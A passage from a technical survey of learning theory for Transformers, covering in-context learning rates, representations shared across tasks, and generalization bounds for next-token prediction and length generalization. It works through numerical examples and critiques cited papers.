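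In-context risk is an average over tasks, so a minimax lower bound, which concerns the worst task, doesn't show that these rates are optimal. The average can be much lower. For example, if every task were the zero function, always predicting 0 would give no error. Ma and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on the average. For their task distributions, even a predictor designed with full knowledge of the test distribution can't achieve a faster rate.

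Test tasks may also be distributed differently from training tasks. Let E be the mean squared distance between the Transformer's predictions and the posterior mean on pretraining tasks, and suppose all targets lie between −B and B. Ma and colleagues bound the excess risk on the test tasks by

$$4B\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,E}\;+\;2\times(\text{error of the posterior mean on the test tasks}).$$

Here χ² + 1 is the average, over test tasks, of how many times more common each task has become. If hard tasks make up 10% of the pretraining mixture and 100% of the test tasks, χ² + 1 is 10. With B = 1 and E = 0.0001, the first term is then 0.13, compared with 0.04 without the shift. A simpler argument gives a much smaller bound in this case. No task becomes more than ten times as common, so the squared distance grows at most tenfold, to 0.001, and contributes at most 0.002. The χ² version is useful when a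 few rare tasks become very common. Neither version covers task types absent from pretraining, for which χ² is infinite.

The theorem requires only that the model and Γ be "sufficiently large", and both may have to grow with the shift, so it gives no number of tasks to compare with the table. When the input distribution changes rather than the tasks, Wakayama and Suzuki show that the extra error is at most proportional to the average distance the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

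Ma and colleagues tested adaptation with a 24-block Transformer on functions that vary in only one direction. The error was lower on smoother tasks, and its logarithm was nearly linear in the predicted exponent 2s/(2s+1). But every prompt had 30 examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast the error falls as n grows. The exponent also ranged only from 0.80 to 0.89, and almost any smooth curve would look nearly linear over such a short range.

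### Inputs on a growing number of surfaces

Even the inputs within one prompt can differ in difficulty. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, let the inputs come from K separate surfaces, and K may grow with n. Surface k has dimension D_k, smoothness s_k and a share π_k of the inputs, so it receives about nπ_k examples. The minimax rate is the average of the separate rates,

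$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,(n\pi_k)^{-2s_k/(2s_k+D_k)} .$$

With n = 10,000, suppose 90% of inputs lie on a curve and 10% on a four-dimensional surface, both with smoothness 1. The curve contributes 0.002 and the surface 0.010, for a total of 0.012. Applying the four-dimensional rate to all inputs would give 0.046. The theorem requires the number of examples on each surface to be at least a fixed power of n. The surfaces must also be far enough apart that the examples near a query all come from the same surface, and noise in the inputs must be small compared with the bandwidth.

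Seo and Kim's softmax Transformer first estimates the direction of the surface near the query, then fits a local polynomial along it. Its error bound separates four sources of error: the within-prompt error, the imprecision of the construction, the finite number of tasks, and training that stops short of the minimum loss. Seo and Kim also prove that, for the hardest distribution of tasks, no value of Γ can lower the within-prompt rate.

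The construction is much less efficient than Ching and colleagues'. Its weights encode the dimension, smoothness and bandwidth for each surface, and a list of candidate shapes to compare with the examples. For two-dimensional surfaces in three-dimensional space and s = 2, the list can have on the order of n²³ entries, or about 10⁴⁶ for n = 100. The number of tasks that suffices is a power of n with an unspecified exponent.

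## How attention can store and use structure shared across tasks

Most of the in-context bounds so far assume that tasks have little in common beyond their smoothness, so the model must learn nearly everything about each task from its prompt. Related tasks often share much more. Suppose a database holds 1,000 facts about every film, and every viewer's ratings depend on the same five combinations of these facts, such as how funny or how violent the film is. A learner that knows these combinations needs only five numbers to describe a new viewer. Statisticians studied such sharing before anyone analysed it for Transformers, and their bounds show how large the gain can be.

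### A representation learned from many tasks

Let every task be a linear function of d numbers with the weight vector Bβ. The d × k matrix B is the same for all tasks, and β holds the k numbers specific to one task. The learner fits B and all the β's together to Γ training tasks with n₁ examples each. For a new task it keeps B and fits only a new β to n examples. If the labels have noise of variance σ², Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, show that the excess risk over the best of all functions, averaged over new tasks, is at most of order

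$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{n_1\Gamma}+\frac kn\right),$$

up to a logarithm. Ordinary regression on the new task alone gives σ²d/n.

The matrix B has dk entries, and all n₁Γ training examples help estimate them. In the film example, ordinary regression needs about 10,000 ratings from a new viewer to reduce its error to 0.1σ², while a learner that knows B needs about 50. The first term falls to 0.1σ² with 50,000 training ratings in total. A nonlinear function, such as a neural network, can replace B, and a measure of the network class's complexity then replaces dk.

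The theorem assumes that n₁ is well above d, so ordinary regression could solve each training task alone. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) avoids this assumption for Gaussian inputs. Its method averages the matrix y²xxᵀ over all training examples and keeps the k strongest directions. Suppose d = 2, half the tasks have the label y = x₁ and the other half have y = −x₁. The average of yx is zero because the two kinds of task cancel. But y²x₁² averages 3 and y²x₂² averages only 1, so the method selects the shared direction, x₁. A few examples per task are enough if there are roughly dk tasks, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's bound has dk² in place of dk because it covers every new task, including one that depends mostly on the least accurately estimated direction.

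These gains require varied training tasks. If no viewer in the training data cares about violence, no amount of data from those viewers can reveal that direction. A poor estimate of B can even make predictions worse. According to Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound, a learned representation reliably beats ordinary regression only if the training examples outnumber those for the new task by a factor much larger than k², which is 25 in the film example.

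*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) assumes only that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculate that its bound for linear tasks is of order k√(d/Γ) + √(k/n). More examples per training task don't reduce the first term, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes 2.5 million viewers. In general, no bound under this assumption can shrink faster than 1/√Γ. If 1% of tasks use a direction that the others don't, there is a 60% chance that 50 training tasks include none of them, however many examples each task has.

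All these methods fit new parameters for each new task. A Transformer with fixed weights has to do this fitting while it processes the prompt, and its weights have to contain the shared structure. The evidence differs greatly in strength for three separate claims: that suitable weights exist, that their existence lowers the error of the empirical risk minimizer, and that ordinary training finds and uses them.

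### Weights that encode the shared structure

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a covering number to measure how much tasks share. A family of tasks has *task dimension* d_f if, for every r up to 1, there is a set of order r^(−d_f) functions such that every task is within r of one of them, in root-mean-square distance over the inputs. Linear tasks with k bounded coefficients have d_f = k.

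The definition also covers tasks that aren't combinations of a few shared features. One example is the family of tent-shaped functions with slope 1 whose position varies between 0 and 1. Moving a tent by r changes its value by at most r at any input, so about 1/r positions cover the family and d_f = 1. Representing all these tents accurately would take many fixed features. The family of all functions with slope at most 1 has no finite task dimension, because its covering number grows exponentially in 1/r.

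The functions in the cover serve as *anchor functions* h₁, …, h_C. The network stores them, and the prompt only has to show which of them are close to the new task f. As with Shi and Liao's anchor points, only two terms of each squared distance matter after softmax. One is ‖h_l‖², the average of h_l(x)² over the inputs, which the network can store. The other depends on the average of f(x)h_l(x), which the prompt's examples can estimate. Each anchor therefore gets the score

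$$M\Big(\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,h_l(x_i)-\|h_l\|^2\Big),$$

and the prediction at the query is the softmax-weighted average of the anchors' values there.

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the tasks are lines f(x) = ax, and the anchors have slopes −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A prompt has inputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with labels 0.18, 0.36 and 0.54, so the true slope is 0.6. With M = 30, the anchors with slopes 0.5 and 1 score 5.06 and 5.12 and get weights of 0.48 and 0.51. At x = 0.5, the prediction is 0.38, but the correct value is 0.30.

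The wrong anchor scores slightly higher because this prompt's inputs are unusually large. The average of x² is 0.42 in the prompt, while the stored ‖h_l‖² is based on an average of 0.33. Kim and colleagues' linear attention layer has the same weakness. Scoring each anchor by its average squared difference from the labels would give a prediction of 0.28.

The Transformer stores each anchor function as a table of values at points spread over the input domain, with one token for every pair of anchor function and anchor point. The first of its three blocks writes the stored values into the tokens and measures how close the prompt's inputs are to the anchor points. The second block interpolates the anchor functions at those inputs and adds up the scores. The third takes one softmax over all pairs and averages the stored values. For accuracy ε and smoothness s ≤ 1, this takes about

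$$n^2\varepsilon^{-q}\ \text{ parameters, with }\ q=d_f+\frac{3d_x}{s},$$

where d_x is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. The factor 3 comes from the sharpness of the softmax. M has to be of order 1/ε², which magnifies every error in the scores, so the table has to be accurate to about ε³.

Encoding is much simpler when tasks share only the directions that matter. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, study tasks of the form f(x) = g(Bᵀx), where B has perpendicular columns of length 1 and g is any function of k variables with smoothness s ≤ 1. This family has no finite task dimension. If one knows B, a natural predictor is the Nadaraya–Watson average with distances measured only along the shared directions, so that example i gets a weight proportional to

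$$\exp\!\big(-\|B^{\top}(x-x_i)\|^2/h^2\big).$$

Suppose only the first of two coordinates matters, the query is (0, 0), and the prompt has examples at (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0). With h = 0.5, ordinary distances give the first example 5% of the weight, while distances along the first coordinate give it 72%. Attention can produce the latter weights by using Bᵀ as both its query and key matrix, because each score then depends only on Bᵀx and Bᵀx_i. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues call a prediction formula based on these coordinates an *oracle kernel*, because B is unknown. They construct a four-block Transformer with n heads per block that computes the oracle prediction exactly. For linear tasks, the oracle kernel is a least-squares fit in the coordinates Bᵀx, and two blocks with one head each can approximate it.

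However, a single head can't compactly encode everything that several tasks need. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, consider lists of n whole numbers between 1 and M. They require a single attention output from which one linear classifier can read the smallest number and another the largest. A head has only one set of attention weights. If these are higher for large numbers, the smallest number must stand out through its value vector, and vice versa. For a single head, Hsu and Xu prove that the dimension of the value vectors times the number of bits per coordinate must be at least about the smaller of √M and n/2. For lists of 100,001 numbers up to 10¹⁰, this is 50,000, while two separate heads need only about 900 each. The limit is specific to linear classifiers, and a neural network could extract more from the same output.

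### What the empirical risk minimizer gains

For exact labels, Shi and colleagues bound the expected risk of the empirical risk minimizer on new tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon^{-4}}{n}+\frac{n^2\varepsilon^{-q}}{\Gamma}.$$

The middle term is the error from estimating the scores with n examples, magnified by M and then squared. The best ε gives

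$$n^{-1/3}+\Big(\frac{n^2}{\Gamma}\Big)^{2/(q+2)} .$$

With enough training tasks, only the first term remains, and its exponent doesn't depend on any dimension. Shi and colleagues see this as the benefit of pretraining, since high dimensions then require more training tasks rather than longer prompts.

With d_f = 2, d_x = 5, s = 1 and n = 100, q is 17 and the first term is 0.22. The second term falls to 0.22 only at about 2 × 10¹⁰ tasks, for a network with about five billion parameters. With prompts ten times as long, balancing the terms takes about 150,000 times as many tasks. More examples per training task reduce the error in Du and colleagues' bound, but here they increase the second term, because the network grows with n and the training loss uses only the query's label from each prompt.

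The gain over learning each task separately is also smaller than a comparison with the minimax rate suggests. The minimax rate for a single task, n^(−2s/(2s+d_x)), is 0.27 in this example, and the new n^(−1/3) rate is faster only if d_x exceeds 4s. But the minimax rate is for noisy labels, and the labels here are exact. Without any pretraining, copying the label of the nearest example in the prompt gives an error of order n^(−2s/d_x), which is 0.16 here. The n^(−1/3) rate beats this only if d_x exceeds 6s.

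A low task dimension should be worth far more than that. Suppose a learner knows the anchors and picks the one that best fits the labels in the prompt. The anchors are a finite class of about r^(−d_f) functions, so by the oracle inequality for squared loss the error is at most of order

$$r^2+\frac{d_f\ln(1/r)}{n},$$

even with noisy labels. For n = 100 and r = 0.1 this is 0.056. With r = 1/√n it falls almost like d_f/n, the counterpart of the k/n for linear tasks. The slower rate of n^(−1/3) therefore comes from the way the construction scores the anchors and from the analysis of its errors.

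The theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee for realistic prompts. The version with the best ε requires ε to be at most 1/e, which takes more than a million examples per prompt. The constant in front exceeds 3 × 10¹¹ for d_f = 2 and outputs between −1 and 1. Even with unlimited tasks, the bound falls below 1 (the largest possible error from always answering 0) only for prompts with more than 10⁴⁰ examples.

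Shen, Cloninger and colleagues allow Gaussian noise in the labels. For linear tasks with k shared directions, their bound for the empirical risk minimizer is of order

$$\frac kn+\frac{d\,\ln(nd\Gamma)}{\sqrt\Gamma}.$$

The k/n bound also depends strongly on d through its constants, which contain τ²b⁴. Here b is the largest length of an input, and 1/τ is the smallest nonzero variance of the inputs along the shared directions. If all inputs have length b and point equally often in every direction, 1/τ is b²/d, so τ²b⁴ equals d². The bound is then of order kd²/n, which is worse than the d/n of ordinary regression.

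A direct calculation shows that the benefit is real all the same. Let the inputs be Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. One head of linear attention that stores B can predict

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,B^{\top}x_i\Big)\cdot B^{\top}x .$$

This head's mean squared error is exactly ((k + 1)‖β‖² + kσ²)/n, which is 0.11 when k = 5, n = 100 and ‖β‖² = σ² = 1. If d = 1,000 and the weight vector could point in any direction, no method that uses only the prompt can get below 0.9 on average, because 100 examples reveal at most a tenth of the weight vector's squared length. With enough training tasks, the minimizer over a class that contains this head will have about the same error as the head or less. The minimizer therefore gains from structure shared across linear tasks, and the gain can be large.

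For nonlinear tasks of the form g(Bᵀx), the bound is of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+k)}(\ln n)^{1+3k/2}+\frac{nd^2\ln(nd\Gamma)}{\sqrt\Gamma}.$$

The exponent contains k instead of d. For d = 5, k = 2, s = 1 and n = 100, this lowers the within-prompt rate from 0.27 to 0.10, ignoring logarithms. But the better exponent doesn't require other tasks. A learner with a single task can search over all possible matrices B as well as over g. Covering the matrices adds only about dk ln n to the logarithm of the covering number, so the oracle inequality gives an error of order

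$$n^{-2s/(2s+k)}+\frac{dk\ln n}{n}.$$

Training on many tasks removes the second term, dk/n, which is the error from having to find the shared directions. With k = 2, reducing dk/n to 0.1 without that training takes 100 examples for d = 5 and 20,000 for d = 1,000, so the benefit is small in low dimensions but can be decisive in high ones.

### What trained models do

Shi and colleagues compared two Transformers on quadratic polynomials of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one on the whole family and the other on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily, keeping all other training settings the same. They then tested both Transformers and ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes large coefficients, on prompts from the subfamily. Ridge regression fitted all 21 coefficients separately for each prompt. The table gives the mean squared errors.

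| Examples per prompt | Transformer trained on all quadratics | Transformer trained on the subfamily | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The Transformer trained on the subfamily did better with four examples than ridge regression did with 16. It wasn't given the subfamily the tasks came from, so it must have learned this in training. The gain didn't come from a better general estimation method, because with eight or more examples, the Transformer trained on all quadratics did worse than ridge regression.

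The advantage is limited to short prompts. With exact labels, as in Shi and colleagues' theory, 21 examples in general position determine all 21 coefficients, so plain least squares would have no error with 21 or more. A learner that knew the subfamily exactly would typically need only two examples. The trained Transformer still had an error of 0.016 with 20 examples, and that error had almost stopped falling. The model had learned the shared structure only approximately, or used it imperfectly.

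The experiment also does not show that the Transformer stores anchor functions and scores them. Every function in the subfamily is a combination of two fixed polynomials, so the Transformer could instead have learned these two features and fitted their coefficients, much as in Du and colleagues' method. A family like the moving tents would test the anchor theory better, because no small set of features represents it well.

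Shen, Cloninger and colleagues compared the last layer's attention scores after training with four kernels, two of which use only the shared directions. They used inputs of five numbers, two shared directions, prompts with 16 examples and 50,000 training tasks. The nonlinear tasks were random combinations of six polynomials in the two shared coordinates. The table gives the average correlations between the attention scores and each kernel.

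| Kernel | Linear tasks | Nonlinear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shared directions only | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, all directions | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Linear, shared directions only | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Linear, all directions | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the kernels restricted to the shared directions match the attention scores better than the unrestricted kernels. For the nonlinear tasks, the restricted Gaussian kernel correlated positively with the scores on all 5,000 test prompts, while the unrestricted Gaussian kernel had zero or negative correlation on about a fifth of them. This is good evidence that the last layer gives more weight to examples close to the query along the shared directions.

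The evidence for a particular formula is weaker. For linear tasks, the theory predicts the restricted linear kernel, but its correlation of 0.66 is practically the same as the restricted Gaussian kernel's 0.64, and both vary by about 0.25 from prompt to prompt. Even a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Correlation also doesn't show that the predictions depend on these scores, which one could test by altering the attention weights and measuring how the predictions change.

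The trained models had test errors of 0.00008 on linear tasks and 0.0023 on nonlinear ones. These are far below the bounds, whose terms in Γ alone are 0.34 and 27 with all constants set to 1. The bounds therefore can't explain why these models did so well. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues leave open whether gradient training provably finds weights like the ones they construct. However, Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Oko and colleagues that gradient descent can learn a shared subspace for one family of nonlinear tasks.

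## Bounds for text: dependent tokens, documents and longer inputs

Most of the bounds so far assume that examples are independent, that labels are numbers or one of two classes, and that new inputs are at most as long as the training inputs. Text breaks all three assumptions. Every token depends on the ones before it, so a document of 1,000 tokens is not 1,000 independent examples. The label is the next token, which can be any of the V tokens in the vocabulary, where V is often 50,000 or more. And people often give a trained model longer inputs than those it was trained on.

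Language models usually train on *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct next token. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and has no upper limit, so proofs need a way to keep predicted probabilities away from zero. If p is the true distribution of the next token and p̂ the predicted one, the excess risk over the best possible predictor is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p ln(p/p̂), summed over the vocabulary. For example, if two tokens are equally likely, predicting probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 gives a divergence of 0.14.

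### Why counting word sequences fails

Older language models predicted the next word by finding every earlier place in the document where the last r words occurred and counting which words followed. A given sequence of r words occurs about T/V^r times in a document of T words, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 50,000, r = 2 and T = 1,000, that is 0.0000004 times.

An estimate from k observations has a squared error of order 1/k, so counting has a squared error of at least order V^r/T. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) cites a higher lower bound of order V^(r+1)/T, up to logarithms. More documents don't help if each has its own word statistics. Some earlier analyses, including one by Lotfi and colleagues that treats single tokens as data points, avoid this problem by assuming that all documents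 share the same statistics.

### One factor for all documents and one for each

Kong and colleagues assume that the probability of the next word is a product of two factors. The first is the same in all documents and captures general rules of language. The second depends on a hidden context that stays fixed within a document, such as "friends in a bar". Suppose that after "and ordered a" the shared factor is 4 for "beer", 4 for "menu" and 1 for "was", and that the bar context triples the value for "beer" and leaves the others unchanged. The products are 12, 4 and 1, so "beer" has a probability of 71% among these three words, compared with 44% without the context.

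In the model, every word w has two unknown embeddings φ₁(w) and φ₂(w), which are short lists of numbers. The probability of w is proportional to

$$\exp\big(g(u)\cdot\varphi_1(w)\big)\;\exp\big(h(v)\cdot\varphi_2(w)\big),$$

where u contains the first embeddings of the last r₁ words and v the second embeddings of the last r₂ words. The function g is the same everywhere, while each document draws its own h at random. Both are smooth, with smoothness s₁ for g and s₂ ≤ 1 for h. What follows "very glad to" is therefore informative about what follows "really happy to", and a learner can use near repetitions instead of exact ones. With a fixed vocabulary this assumption is empty, because any function on finitely many points is smooth for some constant. It has content only if the constant stays fixed as V grows.

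A Transformer has to estimate h from the document. In the construction by Kong and colleagues, the first attention layer copies the embeddings of the last few words into each position. A feed-forward part then divides each word's second embedding by the shared factor. If general rules make "the" ten times as likely as "beer" at some position, an occurrence of "the" there counts a tenth as much. The second attention layer averages these corrected embeddings over all positions with a similar recent history, which is again the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The shared factor still distorts the length of this average, but its direction approaches that of h. The model therefore requires h to have a fixed length, so that its direction is enough to determine it.

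The size of the weights needed for the copying step depends on the positional encodings. Shi and Liao placed the encodings on a single circle, which required enormous weights. Kong and colleagues use several circles, with the encodings rotating at a different speed on each, much as in the original Transformer. The number of circles grows like ln T, and weights of order (ln T)² are then enough.

### The bound in documents, length and vocabulary

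The training data are N independent documents of T + 1 tokens. The empirical risk minimizer has the lowest average cross-entropy on the last token of each. The benchmark is the true distribution of the next token, given h. Let the Transformer have L blocks, H heads per block, d numbers per token, feed-forward parts of depth k and width m, weights of at most b, and output scores cut off at ±M. If the class is large enough and N, V and T are all sufficiently large, the expected excess risk is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

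$$\frac{M\big(Vd+HLd^2+Lkm^2+L^2k+\ln b\big)}{N}+m^{-4s_1/D_1}+\min_{\lambda}\Big(\lambda^{2s_2}+\frac{M^2}{T\,\rho(\lambda)^{r_2}}\Big)+\kappa^2 .$$

The first term is the estimation error, essentially the number of parameters divided by the number of documents. It comes from a covering bound that doesn't depend on T. The second term is the error in approximating g, a function of D₁ numbers. A feed-forward layer of width m has about m² parameters, so this second term is the familiar W^(−2s/D).

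The third term is the error in estimating h with bandwidth λ. The quantity ρ(λ) is the smallest share of the vocabulary within λ of any word, so about Tρ(λ)^(r₂) positions in the document have a history similar to the current one. The last term, κ², measures how far the word embeddings are from being evenly spread over a sphere.

If the embeddings are spread about as evenly as random points on a sphere with q degrees of freedom, the best choices of m and λ give

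$$\frac VN+N^{-2s_1/(2s_1+D_1)}+T^{-2s_2/(2s_2+qr_2)}+V^{-2s_2/q} .$$

The table evaluates this for N = 10⁹ documents, T = 1,000, V = 50,000, D₁ = 6, q = r₂ = 2 and s₁ = s₂ = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V/N | learning the word embeddings | 0.00005 |
| N^(−2s₁/(2s₁+D₁)) | learning the shared function g | 0.006 |
| T^(−2s₂/(2s₂+qr₂)) | inferring the document's function h | 0.1 |
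| V^(−2s₂/q) | gaps between the word embeddings | 0.00002 |

The third term dominates, and more documents can't reduce it. Halving it requires documents that are eight times as long. Document length and the number of documents play the same roles here as examples per prompt and the number of tasks do in in-context learning. The low values also depend on tiny embeddings, and with q = 49 the third term is 0.87.

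### What the language model leaves out

Kong and colleagues say that their model is a starting point for theory and not a way to generate text. In real text, usually only a few words are plausible at a given position. But their model bounds the scores by M, so no word's probability can exceed e^(2M)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,000 words, M must be at least 5 for any word to have a probability of 1/2. The theory holds the score bounds constant as V grows, so even the most likely word's probability approaches zero.

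The model also excludes cases where a name on the first page becomes relevant again on the last, since only the most recent words and the fixed context matter. Practical training uses every token of a document as a label, while the theorem uses only the last one. A billion documents of 1,000 tokens contain a trillion labels, but the theorem uses only a billion of them. Kong and colleagues leave open whether g can be learned at a faster rate that also improves with T.

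### Learning from one dependent sequence

Using every token requires a bound for dependent data. The blocking argument in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* gives rates without explicit constants. In *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees*, Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues aim to supply the constants. They train on N successive states of a single Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state can include several past observations, so the process can have a short memory.

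The states must stay in a bounded region. If the process starts from two different distributions, the distance between them must shrink by a factor κ < 1 at every step, so the influence of the starting point decays exponentially. The label is an exact and very smooth function of the state. The architecture is more realistic than most, with several softmax heads, layer normalization and smooth activation functions such as GELU.

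The theorem bounds the generalization gap at any time t from N onwards, for all Transformers in the class at once. For s of at least D/2, the bound is of order

$$C_s\left(\kappa^t+\frac{\text{a power of }\ln N}{(1-\kappa)\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where C_s limits the first s derivatives of the loss as a function of the input. For smaller s the middle term falls only like N^(−s/D), but C_s is smaller too, so the theorem uses a different s for different ranges of N. Slow forgetting is expensive. With κ = 0.99 the middle term is 100 times as large as with κ near 0, and it takes about 10,000 times as much data to make up for that.

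The constants are far worse, since the estimate of C_s for one block contains the factor d^(2s³). With states of ten numbers, the 1/√N rate requires s to be at least 5, which makes this factor at least 10²⁵⁰. Limmer and colleagues also provide sharper formulas and code to evaluate them, though their theorem leaves an absolute constant unspecified. The assumptions suit a physical time series better than text, because the next word is not an exact function of the previous ones, and a single document, however long, does not cover the contexts that occur in other documents.

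### An information bound without forgetting

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, need no assumption about forgetting. Their argument is simplest for a finite set of rules. Suppose a sequence comes from one of 1,000 known rules, equally likely beforehand. A Bayesian learner predicts each token with the posterior mean of the rules' predictions. It therefore gives the whole sequence the average of the 1,000 rules' probabilities, which is at least 1/1,000 of the true rule's probability. The learner's total cross-entropy then exceeds the true rule's by at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, no matter how the tokens depend on one another. Over 10,000 tokens, the average excess per token is at most 0.0007.

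In general the total excess equals the information that the sequence carries about the unknown rule. Jeon and Van Roy apply this to text generated by a Transformer with random weights, where each token depends on the previous K. The weights are real numbers, so the proof counts how much information it takes to describe them accurately enough. Averaged over T tokens, the expected excess of the best possible learner is at most

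$$\frac{d\,\max(d,V)}{T}\left(L^2\ln\big(8eK(1+16K)\big)+L\ln\frac{2KT^2}{L}\right).$$

Jeon and Van Roy say this grows like the number of parameters times the depth. For large vocabularies the formula is looser than that, because it counts order dV parameters in every layer when only the last layer has that many.

For d = 512, V = 50,000, L = 6 and K = 1,000, the bound is 0.27 at 10¹¹ tokens. Giving every token the same probability requires no data and has an excess of at most about 1/V, or 0.00002. The bound drops below that only after about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Equal probabilities do this well because the Transformer that generates the text limits its vector of output scores to length 1, so no token can have a probability above about e/V, or 0.005%, and the text is close to random noise. Allowing scores up to R times as large should add only a term in ln R to the proof, so the approach could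 probably handle more realistic text.

The learner must also know the distribution of the weights, the token embeddings and the architecture, and nobody can compute its predictions for a model of realistic size. The theorem therefore describes how accurate predictions from the data could be in principle, without establishing that training reaches that accuracy.

For N documents of T tokens, Jeon and Van Roy split the error into information about what the documents share, divided by NT, and information specific to one document, divided by T. For example, if a shared V × k matrix and k numbers per document determine the word frequencies, the error is of order Vk/(NT) + k/T, up to logarithms. Du and colleagues' bound for shared representations has the same form. Because all tokens help to learn the shared part, Kong and colleagues' rate for g could plausibly improve with T as well, though their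 model is different and much harder.

### A threshold for longer inputs

None of these results covers training on short inputs and testing on longer ones. Without further restrictions no guarantee is possible, because a model could follow the right rule up to 1,000 tokens and a different one after that. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, rule this out by studying *fixed-precision* Transformers, which round every weight and intermediate result to the same finite set of numbers at every input length. These Transformers have no positional encodings, and each token attends only to earlier ones.

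In this arithmetic a sum overflows once it contains enough copies of the same positive number. An attention head can therefore count occurrences of a kind of token only up to some limit. The model summarizes the text so far as one of finitely many states, and it never returns to a state it has left. For example, a model that checks for an a, later a b and later another a passes through at most four states. On the string aabba it changes state three times, at the first a, the first b and the last a.

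We can run the trained model and the target on the same string as one combined system, with an added final state that means "the two have disagreed". This system also never returns to an earlier state, so it can change state at most C times, for some fixed number C. If a very long string leads to disagreement, deleting every letter that didn't change the state leaves a string of at most C letters that leads to the same disagreement, just as aabba reduces to aba. So if the two models agree on all strings of up to C letters, they agree on strings of every length.

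Henry and colleagues prove two upper bounds on C and use the smaller one. Let the trained model have L layers, d numbers per token and h numbers per head, let L′, d′ and h′ be the same quantities for the target, and let F be the number of representable values. V is the size of the alphabet, and R is the number of equal terms that makes a sum overflow. Then

$$C\le\min\left\{R\big(LdF^{\,h+1}+L'd'F^{\,h'+1}\big)+1,\;\binom{RL+V}{V}\right\}.$$

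With two layers and R = 10, the second expression is 231 for two letters, 5.6 × 10¹² for 26 letters and 4 × 10⁷⁵ for a vocabulary of 50,000. With heads of 64 numbers and 100 representable values, the first expression is even larger. R = 10 is also a very generous assumption, because in the usual 16-bit format it takes about 10¹² copies of the smallest positive number to overflow, which raises the threshold for two letters to about 2 × 10²⁴.

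Part of this is unavoidable, since Henry and colleagues show that any such threshold must grow at least linearly with both F and L. Letting the precision grow with the input length would make things worse, as they cite a proof that no computable threshold exists for a richer class of Transformers that can count without limit. With fixed precision, however, the model can't decide which of two symbols forms the majority in a string of arbitrary length.

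### Trading the number of examples for length

In practice nobody trains on all strings up to length C. Suppose the training data are N strings drawn uniformly from all strings of up to T letters. Until the combined system reaches a final state, at least one of the V letters moves it forward at each step. The chance that a string of T letters has moved it all the way is therefore at least

$$a(T)=\Pr\big(\text{at least }C\text{ successes in }T\text{ trials with probability }1/V\big).$$

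For a learner that fits all training labels exactly, the error rate on strings of up to any length from T onwards is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{V}{V-1}\cdot\frac{B\ln F+3\ln(2/\delta)}{N\,a(T)},$$

where B is roughly the number of weights that the data must pin down. Strings that haven't reached a final state may reveal nothing about longer ones, so only a share a(T) of the data is sure to be informative.

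The table shows the effect for two letters and C = 10. The number of examples is relative to the number that very long strings would require.

| Training length T | a(T) | Relative number of examples | Examples × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 letters reduces the number of examples needed 600-fold and the total number of letters 300-fold. There is no guarantee below 10 letters, and extra length beyond 25 doesn't help. Henry and colleagues also construct problems whose expected error is at least of order B/(N a(T)) for a suitable B, so this trade-off does occur in the worst case.

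Local attention, in which some heads attend only to the last w tokens, roughly substitutes for positional information. The first threshold then grows by a factor of wL + 1, and the chance of moving forward can fall from 1/V to V^(−(wL+1)). With V = 2 letters, L = 2 layers and a window of w = 10, the lower value is about one in two million.

### Guess and Check

B depends on the learner. For an empirical risk minimizer that may return any perfect fit, B is on the order of the number of parameters, as in the bound for a finite class. The *Guess and Check* learner repeatedly draws all weights at random until a draw fits every training example. If a random draw reproduces the target with probability q, then ln(1/q) replaces the logarithm of the class size.

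This helps when a large model learns a simple rule. Suppose the target needs only 10 of the 1,000 coordinates per token. A random model computes it if those 10 coordinates have the right weights and the other 990 don't feed into them. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 weights per matrix, and the rest can take any value. Ignoring constants, B is then about 166,000 for a trained model with 12 layers and a target with two layers and 26 letters, compared with 12 million for the empirical risk minimizer.

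Guess and Check is impractical as an algorithm because it could take F^B guesses. Henry and colleagues use it as a model of gradient training, which seems to favour solutions that occupy a large volume of the weight space. They acknowledge that the model is imperfect.

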